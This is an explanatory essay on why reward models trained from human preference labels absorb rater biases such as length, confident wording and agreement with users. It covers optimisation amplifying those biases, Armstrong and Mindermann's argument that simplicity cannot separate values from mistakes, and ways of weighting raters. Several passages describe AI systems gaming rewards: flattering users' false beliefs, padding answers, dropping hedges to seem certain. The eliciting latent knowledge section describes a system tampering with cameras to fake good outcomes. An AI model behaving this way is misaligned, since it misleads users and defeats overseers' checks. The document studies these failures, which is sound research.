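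Confident wording has a similar effect. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. All five models also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with a hedge. In their review, Lamparth and colleagues trace this bias to raters too, citing studies in which raters marked down expressions of uncertainty and noticed fewer factual errors in assertive answers. These studies show that people and models are biased in the same direction, but they don't measure both on a common scale, so they can't show whether the models exaggerate the bias.

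### Why the bias may come first

The threshold rises with the number of bits needed to state a clause, which gives simple biases an advantage. Suppose a real value takes 300 bits to state and saves 0.1 bits per label, twice as much as the length clause. Including the value shortens the total description only after 3,000 labels, compared with about 391 for the length clause. Between those two thresholds, the shortest description includes the bias and leaves out the value.

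Many biases in reward models are very simple. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures several of them by counting characters, line breaks, exclamation marks or the asterisks that produce bold type.

If useful answers tend to be longer, length may also get credit for usefulness, a value that the model hasn't learned yet. Once the model includes usefulness, that part of the saving disappears, but the part that comes from raters' mistakes remains because usefulness doesn't predict them.

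Neural networks also tend to learn simple patterns first. For each training pair, Singhal and colleagues recorded how far a reward model scored the chosen answer above the rejected one, averaged over several passes through the data. Most gaps were close to zero. Where the gap was large in either direction, the model usually scored the longer answer higher, even when the rater had chosen the shorter one. The model seems to have learned mostly from a small set of easy pairs.

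Pretraining can narrow the difference in description length between values and biases, but some biases stay simple inside a trained reward model. Fein and colleagues found that length and hedging each correspond largely to a single direction in a reward model's internal activity. Subtracting that direction reduced the bias without a significant loss of accuracy. They couldn't do the same for agreement with the user, because their correction made the models less likely to accept right suggestions as well as wrong ones, or did other damage. Users are often right, so agreement is hard to separate from correctness.

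### What optimisation does with a small bias

A language model trained against a biased reward model can end up far more biased than the raters. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal result of training gives each answer a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × e^(βr),

where r is the answer's score and β rises as the penalty weakens. Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's false belief 20 per cent of the time, and 65 per cent of raters prefer agreement. In the Bradley-Terry formula, that preference is a score gap of 0.62. If all agreeing answers have one score and all correcting answers another, the trained model agrees 32 per cent of the time at β = 1, 85 per cent at β = 5 and 99 per cent at β = 10.

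When a bias that raters share puts the worse of two answers ahead, stronger optimisation favours that answer. Random errors shrink the gap between the two answers without reversing it, so stronger optimisation still favours the better one.

Shapira and colleagues tested this by generating several answers to each prompt and keeping the one the reward model scored highest. As the number of candidates grew, the selected answers agreed with the user's mistake more often on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher than correction, and less often where it scored correction higher.

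A bias towards longer answers can account for nearly all of the gain in reward from training. Singhal and colleagues found that on WebGPT, only 2 per cent of the gain came from better scores at a given length, and the rest came from writing longer answers. The figure was 27 per cent for RLCD and 53 per cent for Stack. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, simulated raters preferred the resulting answers over those of the starting model 56 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent when the real reward model was used. The simulated raters were AI models that may favour length, which would inflate both results.

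A developer who knows about one bias can subtract it from the score, but training may then exploit another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a Skywork reward model, with and without a penalty for each token. The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. The likely reason is that dropping hedges shortens the answer, which reduces the penalty, and makes it sound more certain, which raises the reward model's score.

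### When the pattern is a real preference

People probably want some of these patterns. A list can make instructions easier to follow, and a longer answer often contains more information. Lamparth and colleagues cite Hu and colleagues (2025), who attribute part of the correlation between length and reward to information content. They also cite Bu and colleagues (2025), who found that two methods of removing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favour the longer answer.

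Bharadwaj and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained their reward models to reject all five features. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, mostly because of improvements on vagueness and jargon. But disagreement rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for structure and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for flattery, because the reward models had not been favouring those features more than people did. For structure, the correction removed something people liked. It is harder to say whether people's liking for flattery deserves the same respect, and we can't decide that by measuring agreement with the human majority.

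Results for length also vary with the task. On Stack, training on the balanced comparisons produced answers of 148 tokens instead of 257, and the simulated raters preferred the shorter ones 57 per cent of the time. People sometimes prefer shorter answers too. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test set of real votes in which people chose the shorter answer over one that was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting.

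If people want length only for some questions, more data can help. Suppose half of the 100 affected comparisons in the example are requests for instructions, where raters choose the long answer 45 times out of 50. The other half are yes-or-no questions, where they choose it 20 times out of 50. A clause that favours length only for instructions would reduce the exceptions from 220 to 210. If the extra condition takes 25 bits, it makes the total description shorter once there are about 1,340 comparisons. With fewer, the shortest description favours length for both kinds of question and gets most of the yes-or-no questions wrong.

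Even the finer clause leaves open whether the raters were right to want long instructions or had mistaken length for thoroughness.

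## Can simplicity tell what people value from how they err?

A rule that describes raters' liking for long answers has the same length whether the liking is a value or a mistake. Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, could still help if the complete account of what raters want and how they err were simpler under one reading than the other. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that the principle can't distinguish between the two readings, and that some of the simplest accounts are absurd.

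### What is the keyboard worth?

In a well-known experiment, researchers asked American students whether they would buy a product for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then what price they would pay. The digits had nothing to do with the product but strongly affected the prices the students gave, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

Armstrong has turned the experiment into a small model. A student values a cordless keyboard at $25 and, if nobody has mentioned a number, names a price that varies randomly around $25 with a standard deviation of $5. After hearing a number s, the student names a price that varies around

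¾ × 25 + ¼ × s.

A student whose digits are 90 offers about $41, and one whose digits are 10 offers about $21.

The shortest account of these prices is that every student places the same value on the keyboard and makes random errors, but it fits badly. If all two-digit numbers are equally common, this account needs about 0.8 bits more per answer than one that includes the formula, even with the best choice of price and noise. If the formula takes 40 bits to state, including it shortens the whole description after about 50 answers. So we can't use a preference for simplicity to dismiss anchoring as noise.

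But the formula could describe either a bias or the student's values. Perhaps the keyboard is worth $25 to the student, and a bias pulls the stated price a quarter of the way towards the last number heard. Or perhaps hearing a number changes what the keyboard is worth to the student, who then reports that value with only random error. Both accounts contain the same formula, take about the same number of bits and predict the same prices, so asking more students won't show which is right.

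The choice matters to anyone who acts on it. If hearing a number changes the keyboard's value to a customer, a shop assistant who mentions the number 99 benefits the customer by making the keyboard worth $43.50 to them. If anchoring is a bias, the assistant has led the customer to overpay.

The 20-bit clause about length in the running example has the same ambiguity.

### Accounts made of a planner and a reward

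Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a planner-reward pair (p, R). The reward R assigns each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p turns a reward into a policy, which specifies what to do in every situation. The planner includes all the person's skill, bias and carelessness. A pair is compatible with the person if p(R) = π, where π is the policy the person actually follows.

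For a rater, a situation is a prompt with two answers, and the actions are choosing the left or the right one. The policy is the rater's choice for every possible pair of answers, including pairs the rater will never see. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that an observer knows this whole policy and how the environment works. No developer knows that much, but the assumption makes their negative result stronger, because if an observer can't infer the rater's values from the complete policy, collecting more labels won't help.

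Compatibility does not restrict R, because a planner that ignores its input and always produces π is compatible with every reward. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that a description of how things are cannot establish how they ought to be without a further assumption.

Acting on a guess can therefore go badly wrong. Regret is the difference between the best reward a system could have obtained and the reward it did obtain. A 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues implies that whatever a system does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest possible. Suppose a system must choose between A and B, each worth anything from −1 to 1. Always choosing A has a regret of 2 if A is worth −1 and B is worth 1. Tossing a coin has an average regret of 1 both in that case and when the values are swapped, so hedging only halves the worst-case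 average regret.

Learning theory has many results of this kind, and the usual remedy is to prefer simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann tried this by measuring each pair's Kolmogorov complexity.

### Absurd accounts with short descriptions

The table applies Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs to a hypothetical rater who values useful advice and is sometimes misled by length. They call the middle three pairs degenerate. The planner −p is defined by −p(R) = p(−R), so given any reward, it does what p would do given the opposite reward.

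| Pair | Account of the rater | What a system would do if it maximised the reward |
|---|---|---|
| (p, R) | Wants useful advice and is sometimes misled by length | Give useful advice |
| (p_π, 0) | Wants nothing and chooses by fixed habit | Anything, since all answers are worth the same |
| (p_g, R_π) | Wants exactly what he or she chooses and never errs | Give the answers the rater would choose, mistakes included |
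| (−p_g, −R_π) | Wants the opposite of every choice and always fails | Give the answers the rater would reject |
| (−p, −R) | Wants useless advice and is very bad at choosing it | Give useless advice |

The planner p_π always produces π. The greedy planner p_g takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward R_π is 1 for the action the rater takes and 0 for any other. All five pairs reproduce the rater's choices exactly.

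The degenerate pairs are short because each can be built from the shortest compatible pair with a few extra instructions. A program that prints the shortest pair can be extended with an instruction to apply the planner to the reward, which yields the policy π. Another short instruction wraps π in a planner that ignores its input, and the reward is set to the constant 0. The pair (p_π, 0) therefore takes at most a few more bits than the shortest compatible pair. For (p_g, R_π), the program instead builds a reward that checks whether an action matches π and a planner that maximizes reward. The remaining degenerate pair adds two minus signs to this one.

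If the sensible pair took 10,000 bits and these instructions took 50, no degenerate pair would need more than 10,050. This holds even if the sensible pair is the shortest of all.

The negated pair (−p, −R) takes only two more minus signs to describe than (p, R). Negating it again gives back (p, R), so neither description can be much longer than the other. Even if we ruled out the degenerate pairs in some other way, we would therefore still have an account in which the rater wants the opposite of what we think they want.

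In a talk about the result, Armstrong says that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be that people are fully rational and always make the best possible decision. A reward model that reproduces all its raters' biases as rewards treats the raters much as if this were true.

### What the proof needs from the programming language

The proof depends on the instructions being short. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if none of the operations that build the alternative pairs adds more than c bits. They admit that some languages are not reasonable for any small c. For instance, a language could encode the sensible pair as the single symbol 0 and give every other pair a very long encoding. They argue that these operations are simple in ordinary languages. Finding a maximum, for example, takes a loop, a comparison and a stored value.

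They don't calculate the constant c, which could matter. Algorithmic statistics usually ignores constants, but someone who halves an explanation's prior probability for each extra bit can't ignore them. If the two minus signs take 10 bits, the negated pair starts out about 1,000 times less likely than the sensible one. Both pairs predict the same choices, so no evidence would change those odds, and the odds might seem good enough to act on.

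However, the advantage can go to the wrong pair. Engineers often describe a problem by the costs to minimise instead of the rewards to maximise. In a language whose built-in search looks for the lowest number, the shortest account of a rater might be a list of how bad each answer is, with a search for the least bad. A system that treated this list as rewards would be using the negated pair. The 10 bits depend on whether the language's designers thought in costs or rewards, not on the rater.

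### Is the sensible account longer than the absurd ones?

Armstrong and Mindermann have proved that, assuming a c-reasonable language, the degenerate pairs have close to the minimum complexity and the negated pair is about as complex as the sensible one. They also conjecture that the sensible pair is well above the minimum, so that preferring simpler pairs would lead us to reject it, but they call their arguments for this mostly qualitative.

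One argument is that human irrationality is complicated. A sensible pair has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, including why anchoring seems to affect the price of chocolate more than that of wine. Another argument is that judgements of rationality depend on who is judging. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a choice between gambles that often violates standard decision theory. Respondents disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A pair that fits one person's judgements of rationality therefore contains information about that person's culture and history as well as the rater's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have studied rationality for thousands of years without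 finding a simple way to extract values from behaviour.

None of this settles the conjecture. Human bias is complex, so the sensible pair is long, but the policy is long too, and a program for the pair needs only a short addition to produce the policy. If people's choices come from something like a reward and a flawed planner, the shortest program for the policy might work by computing that reward and planner. Programs for the degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because they would contain the sensible pair.

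Armstrong answers that the sensible pair determines both the policy and how far each choice falls short of the best one. The degenerate pairs need no detail about bias, because in two of them the person never falls short and in the third the person always fails completely. The sensible pair therefore has to be longer than the degenerate ones, unless a short program can calculate people's shortcomings from their behaviour alone.

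An earlier version of the paper assumed that this information stays complex once the policy is known. A NeurIPS reviewer (2018) called this a strong assumption without a justification and asked for an upper limit on the constant. The reviewer still expected the central claim to be true, and raised the paper's score after finding the authors' explanation convincing.

A calculation with invented numbers suggests that simplicity would fail to separate values from mistakes even if the conjecture were false. Suppose the shortest program for a rater's policy takes 5,000 bits and consists of 100 clauses, each of which is either a value or a mistake. Marking every clause as one or the other takes at most 100 bits, so the sensible pair is at most about 2 per cent longer than the policy. The conjecture would then be true only by a small margin, or false. But there are 2^100 ways to mark the clauses,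 and simplicity can't identify the right one because nearly all of them need about the same number of bits and they all predict the same choices.

### Would the same argument defeat physics?

Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, which resemble a planner and a reward. Physics also allows a degenerate account, with empty initial conditions and a law that lists everything that ever happens. If such accounts made Occam's razor useless, it would fail in physics too, yet scientists rely on it all the time.

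In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong compares general relativity with a rival theory that makes exactly the same predictions. No data can distinguish them, but this does no harm, because anyone who wants a prediction can use either. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also make identical predictions, but a system that tries to satisfy those preferences will act differently depending on which account it uses.

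Asking what the rater would do in hypothetical situations can't show which pair is right. The policy in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already includes what the rater would choose in every situation, real or hypothetical, and the pairs agree on all of it. Physics is different, because physicists also want to know what would have happened if things had been different, and a law that only lists actual events doesn't cover that.

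### Counting the planner and the reward differently

One proposed fix is to penalise complexity in the planner more than complexity in the reward. In the running example, suppose a planner that picks the better answer takes 10 bits to describe, the value placed on useful advice takes 60, and the clause about length takes 20.

| Account | Planner (bits) | Reward (bits) | Total | Total with planner counted twice | Total with reward counted twice |
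|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length is a mistake | 30 | 60 | 90 | 120 | 150 |
| Length is a value | 10 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 170 |
| The rater has only habits | 90 | about 0 | 90 | 180 | 90 |

If the planner's complexity counts double, the simplest account treats the mistake as a value, and if the reward's does, the simplest account has no values in it. The account in which length is a mistake lies between these two, so it is never the simplest on its own at any weighting, and it ties only when the planner and the reward count equally. A heavy penalty on complex planners would make anchoring look like a real change in what the keyboard is worth, while a heavy penalty on complex rewards would make it hard to recognise tastes that really are complicated, such as those in food and music.

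Limiting only one part doesn't help either, since every degenerate pair has a trivial planner or a trivial reward. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a simple rule can divide situations into two groups, with the zero-reward account covering one and the greedy account the other. We could then describe a rater as acting only from habit when comparing answers about jewellery, and with perfect judgement when comparing answers about tax. We can spread the complexity over the planner and the reward in any proportion by changing the division.

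To use R_π, the greedy planner has to run the policy once for each available action, which only doubles the running time when there are two answers. Leonid Levin's measure adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so the doubling adds one bit. A stricter measure adds the running time itself, and there the penalty could be large. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid it by letting the planner read the reward's source code, detect that the reward is a wrapper around a policy, and run the policy once.

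### Assumptions that no behaviour can supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about the planner or the reward that observation can't provide. They don't consider this hopeless, because people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must already share assumptions that go beyond simplicity.

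We can settle the keyboard example by assuming only that hearing a number can't change what a keyboard is worth. The formula then has to go into the planner, and we can infer from the students' answers that the keyboard is worth $25 and that the pull is a quarter. The corresponding assumption for raters would be that length has no value in itself. This is riskier, because people may want longer answers when they ask for instructions.

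Reward model training already includes such an assumption. Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour often assume "noisy rationality", in which a person chooses an option with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. For a choice between two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The planner is therefore fixed before training begins. Its only faults are random errors, mostly when the answers are close in value, so the reward has to account for every pattern in the labels. A reward model trained on the students' prices under this assumption would assign keyboards a higher value for people who have just heard the number 90.

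*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, replaces noisy rationality with a planner that can have specific biases, such as short-sightedness or a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. It then infers the preferences and the biases together from the data. This works if the right biases are on the list, but the effects of any omitted bias are still attributed to the reward or the noise.

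A known bias can even make values easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so an observer can't infer their preference from the move. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the preferred reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can tell which one it is. An observer who wrongly assumes the optimist is rational would have to conclude that they don't mind the hole.

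Assumptions can also restrict the reward. Davidson and colleagues (2025) represent goals as programs built from simpler components in a language with a fixed grammar, and use these programs to infer someone's goal from a few samples of behaviour. The grammar excludes many strange goals, but its designers decide which ones. A grammar that could express "the answer with more words" would still allow length as a goal.

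Inferring values also requires an assumption about manipulation. A person's complete policy includes what they do after seeing misleading advertisements, taking drugs or undergoing forced brain surgery. If a misleading advertisement leads someone to buy a product, one explanation is that it changed their reward and the purchase satisfies the new one. Another is that their reward stayed the same and the advertisement made them act against it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system that assigns even a small probability to the first explanation may increase its expected reward by turning people into buyers who are very easy to satisfy.

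### Learning the mistakes from data

A developer could try to learn the planner instead of listing biases by hand. Shah and colleagues tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). They trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans, then used it to infer the reward.

The theorem implies that the method needs information beyond behaviour. One option is to include tasks for which the developer already knows the reward, because any departure from the best action in those tasks must come from the planner. Another is to start training from a noisily rational planner and hope that it changes only as far as the behaviour requires.

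Learning the planner sometimes gave better results than assuming the wrong bias. But the method requires a planner that can be trained by small adjustments, and replacing an exact planner with a trainable approximation reduced accuracy far more than learning the bias improved it. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems will need a middle ground between learning everything from data and relying on known human biases.

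That was a practical failure, and better networks might overcome it. A more basic limitation of using known rewards is that the planner has to be the same in other tasks. In the keyboard example, we could ask students what they would pay for a $25 gift card. We know what the card is worth, but so do they, so they would probably ignore the number they had just heard. A planner learned from gift cards would have no anchoring bias, and the observer would mistake the anchored keyboard prices for the students' real values. Similarly, raters may make few mistakes on questions with obvious answers, which are the easiest for a developer to use.

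### Inferring goals from how hard they are to achieve

In *The learning theoretic agenda* (2023), a research programme for a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, Vanessa Kosoy rejects Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion. Kosoy agrees that a reward for following a given policy makes that policy look optimal, but argues that behaviour can still reveal goals.

Kosoy's proposal compares the complexity of a goal with the complexity of achieving it. Take a policy π and a candidate goal U, and look for the shortest policy that does at least as well as π by the standard of U. The policy's goal-directedness with respect to U is roughly

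(length of that shortest policy) − (length of U) − (length of the assumptions about the world).

A high value means the goal has a short description but pursuing it this well takes a long program. Kosoy looks for the goal that gives the highest value.

This excludes all the absurd accounts. Stating R_π takes about as many bits as stating the policy, so the difference is around zero. With a reward of zero everywhere, a one-line policy does as well as any other. If a rater wanted the opposite of R, the rater's choices would serve that goal so badly that a very short policy could do as well. The proposal excludes the negated pair because it favors goals that people are good at achieving. That is also an assumption about the planner, but it is more plausible and general than a list of biases.

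Unfortunately, the measure barely distinguishes between possible goals in preference data. A policy that picks the better of two answers according to U needs only a program for U and an instruction to compare the results. The shortest successful policy is therefore hardly longer than U, whether U is usefulness, length or a mixture. Even for harder tasks, a short program can find good actions for any goal by trying an astronomical number of plans. Kosoy regards the version based only on program length as a toy model and expects a realistic one to count computing time. Counting computing time would help with a game like chess, where the rules for winning are short but playing well takes a lot of computation, but it wouldn't help much with a rater who reads two answers and picks one.

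*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, offers a different measure, based on a method for inferring rewards from behaviour. It works with one known goal or a set of candidate goals, so someone still has to supply the candidates.

Kosoy also observes that we recognise irrational behaviour as irrational, and that people act differently after learning about their biases. On this view, a bias is not a basic fact about what someone wants. Students who learn about anchoring, for example, might well change the prices they give. But their complete policy includes what they would say after learning about it, and that policy is equally consistent with the explanation having changed their values. Giving more weight to the later answer is a sensible normative assumption, though Slovic and Tversky's participants show that people's second thoughts can depend on which argument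 they hear.

Kosoy's programme mentions sophistication as well, but only as a way to separate the structured information in an environment from the random information.

### Looking inside the program

Two programs with identical behaviour can work in different ways, and the difference may reveal the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Alice has a full house that only one possible hand could beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls. Her call is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe from his confidence that she will.

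If Alice were a computer program, we could look at the code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. The structure function does not depend on such differences.

Reading the code helps only if a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents the chance of winning. Patterns of activity in a human brain have no labels, so someone has to work out what each one represents. In practice, we would find out what Alice wants by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards. But as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, we would interpret her behaviour using the assumptions we normally make about other people.

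### Why better prediction doesn't help

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano poses what he calls the easy goal inference problem. Suppose we have unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers even this problem wide open.

Even a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a system imitate that person, mistakes included, so making the model more accurate, which is usually how developers can improve one, is not enough. To do better than the person, the system needs a model of human error to identify which parts of the behaviour to discard. Christiano writes that this error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair", and he doubts that writing one down would be any easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour.

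In the running example, a developer who selected models by their accuracy on new labels would choose the rule with the length clause, even though its verdicts are worse by the raters' own values.

Christiano accepts that a simple error model can be good enough in a narrow domain, where people behave almost rationally. It might work for driving, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. Preference data cover both kinds of question. Random slips may explain most wrong labels on simple arithmetic, but they don't explain well how people judge long answers about politics or medicine.

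He also says the question may have no good answer. Human decisions come from messy processes shaped by evolution, and a principled attempt to find what the brain optimises would most likely arrive at reproductive success, which is not what we want a reward model to learn.

### Predicting the rater instead of the truth

Raters can also make mistakes because they lack information. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a system that searches for actions whose results look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The predictive model may contain information about the tampering, but the images don't reveal it.

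Developers might train a model to report what is really happening, using labels from people who look at the images. The model could fit these labels by working out either what happened or what a person who saw the images would believe. Both methods give the same answers when the images are accurate. When the images are misleading, the labels are wrong, and only the second method predicts them.

The same applies to raters who compare answers. Suppose 100,000 labels include 2,000 errors, in which raters chose the worse answer because the better one contains a true statement they believe is false. A model that judges the answers correctly fails to predict those 2,000 labels, and recording which ones they are takes about 14,100 bits. A model that includes the raters' beliefs could predict all the labels. It gives the shorter description if adding those beliefs takes fewer than 14,100 bits, and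 it will also predict new labels more accurately.

In terms of planners and rewards, such a model has learned something close to R_π, a reward for whatever the rater would choose. Unlike a fixed clause about length, this model can apply to mistakes no rater has made yet. If a language model finds a new way to make a false statement convincing, a good model of the rater will predict that the rater would believe it, and so will score it highly.

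Preferring simpler explanations could make this worse, because a description of what an ordinary rater knows about medicine may be much shorter than a description of medicine itself. More labels from the same raters wouldn't remove the shorter description's advantage.

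## When one rater differs from the rest, is it an error?

Suppose one rater in a pool of 67 likes numbered lists and picks answers that use them, whatever the question. Another rater is blind, listens to answers through a screen reader, and rejects those built from tables and rows of emoji. No other rater does either. Most people would call the first habit a quirk and the second a reasonable need. A short clause can describe each, so neither is random error. Whether a two-part code includes such a clause depends first on whether the data record who gave each label.

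### Labels with and without names

No published study seems to have done this calculation, so the numbers are invented. The pool has produced 10,000 labels, 150 of them from the rater who likes lists. A general rule contradicts a quarter of all the labels, including a quarter of this rater's. A 20-bit clause about lists, which applies to this rater only, lowers the rater's share of exceptions from 25 to 15 per cent. It saves

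150 × [H(0.25) − H(0.15)] = 150 × (0.811 − 0.610) ≈ 30 bits.

The clause saves 10 bits more than it takes to state, so the model includes it, though a developer who allows a little slack could leave it out. With 300 labels from the same rater, the clause would save 60 bits.

Without the raters' names, a program that uses the clause has to specify which 150 of the 10,000 labels it covers. That takes log C(10,000, 150), or about 1,100 bits, to save 30. Applying the clause to everyone is no better. Suppose it reverses the general rule's predictions on 25 of this rater's comparisons and is right on 20 of them. At the same frequency, it would reverse about 1,640 predictions on the other raters' comparisons, of which some 1,230 had been right. The shortest description therefore omits the clause and counts the rater's quirk as noise.

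A rater can sometimes be identified from the prompts. If raters write their own prompts and this one asks only about gardening, the phrase "questions about gardening" might pick out their labels in 10 bits. Those 10 bits would cancel the clause's net saving at 150 labels, but at 300 labels the clause would still save 30 bits more than it takes to state. The reward model would then favour lists for everyone who asks about gardening.

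These figures also hold for the blind rater if the clause about tables and emoji is as long and corrects as many labels. More such raters help only if the data include names. If ten of the 67 raters use screen readers and together give 1,500 labels, the clause saves about 300 bits, and naming the ten takes only 38. Without names, specifying which 1,500 labels are theirs takes about 6,100 bits.

### Estimating how often each rater errs

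The classical way to use rater identities comes from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from patient records when nobody knows the patient's true response. The documentation for Stan, a statistical programming language, applies the same model to diagnostic tests, treating each test as a rater of whether the patient has the condition.

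The model has a table of probabilities for each rater. For preference data, one entry might be the chance that this rater chooses B when A is truly better. We could fill in the tables by counting if we knew the true labels, and we could work out the probable true labels if we knew the tables. The algorithm starts with a guess and alternates between these two steps. No step makes the observed labels less probable, and the estimates settle at a local optimum, which may not be the best overall.

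A single rater with a good enough record can outweigh a majority. Suppose two raters who are right 60 per cent of the time choose A, and one who is right 90 per cent of the time chooses B. If A and B are equally likely to be better before anyone votes, the weight for A is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036 and the weight for B is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144. The probability that B is better is therefore 80 per cent, although a majority vote would choose A.

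In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied this model to MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with "tie" as a third possible label. They scored each rater's reliability as their average chance of giving the true label. The mean among MultiPref's 227 raters was 0.646, and the lowest scores mostly belonged to people who had labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate. Training then gave less weight to comparisons on which reliable raters disagreed.

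This raised the win rate of a Llama model trained by DPO on MultiPref from 43.7 to 46.6 per cent on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests. With a Qwen model the rate fell from 78.2 to 77.1, although most of the other results favoured the method. Dropping the comparisons on which raters had reported least confidence took the Llama model to 45.2, about half of the gain. The method also increased the share of MultiPref's comparisons that were ties, from 12 per cent under an ordinary vote to 29 per cent. Huang and colleagues drop ties from training, so much of the disputed data is lost.

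HelpSteer2 doesn't include rater identities, so Huang and colleagues used each rating's position in the list as a substitute. The ratings attributed to one rater may therefore come from many people. Scores still mostly improved on this dataset too, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from handling disputed comparisons cautiously rather than from knowing the individuals.

The model assumes that every comparison has one true label. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they don't intend it "to force a single objectively correct answer", but the calculation still treats a sincere minority view as error. Suppose each comparison has two possible labels, and a rater shares the majority's view on half the comparisons and holds the opposite view on the other half. The rater follows his or her own view 90 per cent of the time. If the estimated truth follows the majority, the rater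 matches it on 90 per cent of the first half and 10 per cent of the second, or 50 per cent overall, which is the same rate as random guessing. The model will therefore give the rater's votes no weight, even on the half where the rater is right 90 per cent of the time. If the dataset contained only the contested half, the rater's estimated accuracy would be 10 per cent, and the model would count each of the rater's votes as evidence for the opposite answer.

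Raters who share a bias have the reverse advantage. They agree with one another, so the model scores them as reliable.

### One score for people who want different things

Even when a dataset records who gave each label, the reward model normally receives only the prompt and the answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the model's input. A rater's identity is one example, and so is the day of the week if it affects people's choices.

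Their main example is an assistant for college applicants. Raters say whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 20 per cent of raters have low incomes and value the information at 10 points, while the other 80 per cent find it a nuisance and value it at −1. The average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so including the information does more good than harm. But 80 per cent of raters prefer the alternative, so the reward model scores the information lower.

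Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers the answer to a randomly chosen alternative. The Borda count is an old voting rule that lets voters gain by misreporting their preferences. It also ignores how much each person cares. If the grant information were worth only 2 points to low-income students, its average value would be −0.4, yet every label would be the same, so no method could use those labels to tell the two situations apart.

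That argument assumes that people always choose the answer they value more. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people with stronger preferences choose more predictably, so the labels contain some information about strength. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that this information isn't enough to recover the average preference if the labels are anonymous. Suppose 80 per cent of raters value answer A 1 point above B, and 20 per cent value it 6 points below. About 58.5 per cent of labels will favour A, even though raters on average value it 0.4 points below B. The labels would split about the same way if every rater valued A 0.34 points above B.

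Knowing which labels came from the same person lets us tell the two pools apart. If everyone judged this pair twice, 43 per cent of people in the divided pool would favour A both times, compared with 34 per cent in the uniform one. Shirali and colleagues use this kind of information to improve DPO. They pair each label with another from the same user, estimate how much the gap between two answers varies from person to person, and add a correction for that variance to the training objective. The correction is approximate, but it doesn't require users' names or profiles.

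A single score can also favour an answer that no one strongly prefers. In one example, a third of raters strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium length. Medium has the lowest average value but the highest Borda count. It beats each rival only 50.3 per cent of the time, but a policy trained hard enough on the scores would still choose it. The ranking can also depend on which answers the developer included. In another example with three answers, raising the third answer's share of the alternatives from 2 to 4 per cent changes which of the other two ranks higher.

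These examples are small and artificial, so Shirali and colleagues looked for the effect in a survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric car. They estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, though it was each group's second or third choice. The average reward was highest for "not at all likely".

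### Models that keep the disagreement

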